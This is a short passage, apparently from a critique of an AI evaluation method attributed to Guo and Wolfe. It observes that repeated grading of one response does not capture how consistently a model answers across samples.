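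Grading the same response five times reduces noise in the grading, but Guo and Wolfe don't describe comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. A flat "Yes" could therefore pass whether the model answers yes in all 20 samples or in 14 of them.
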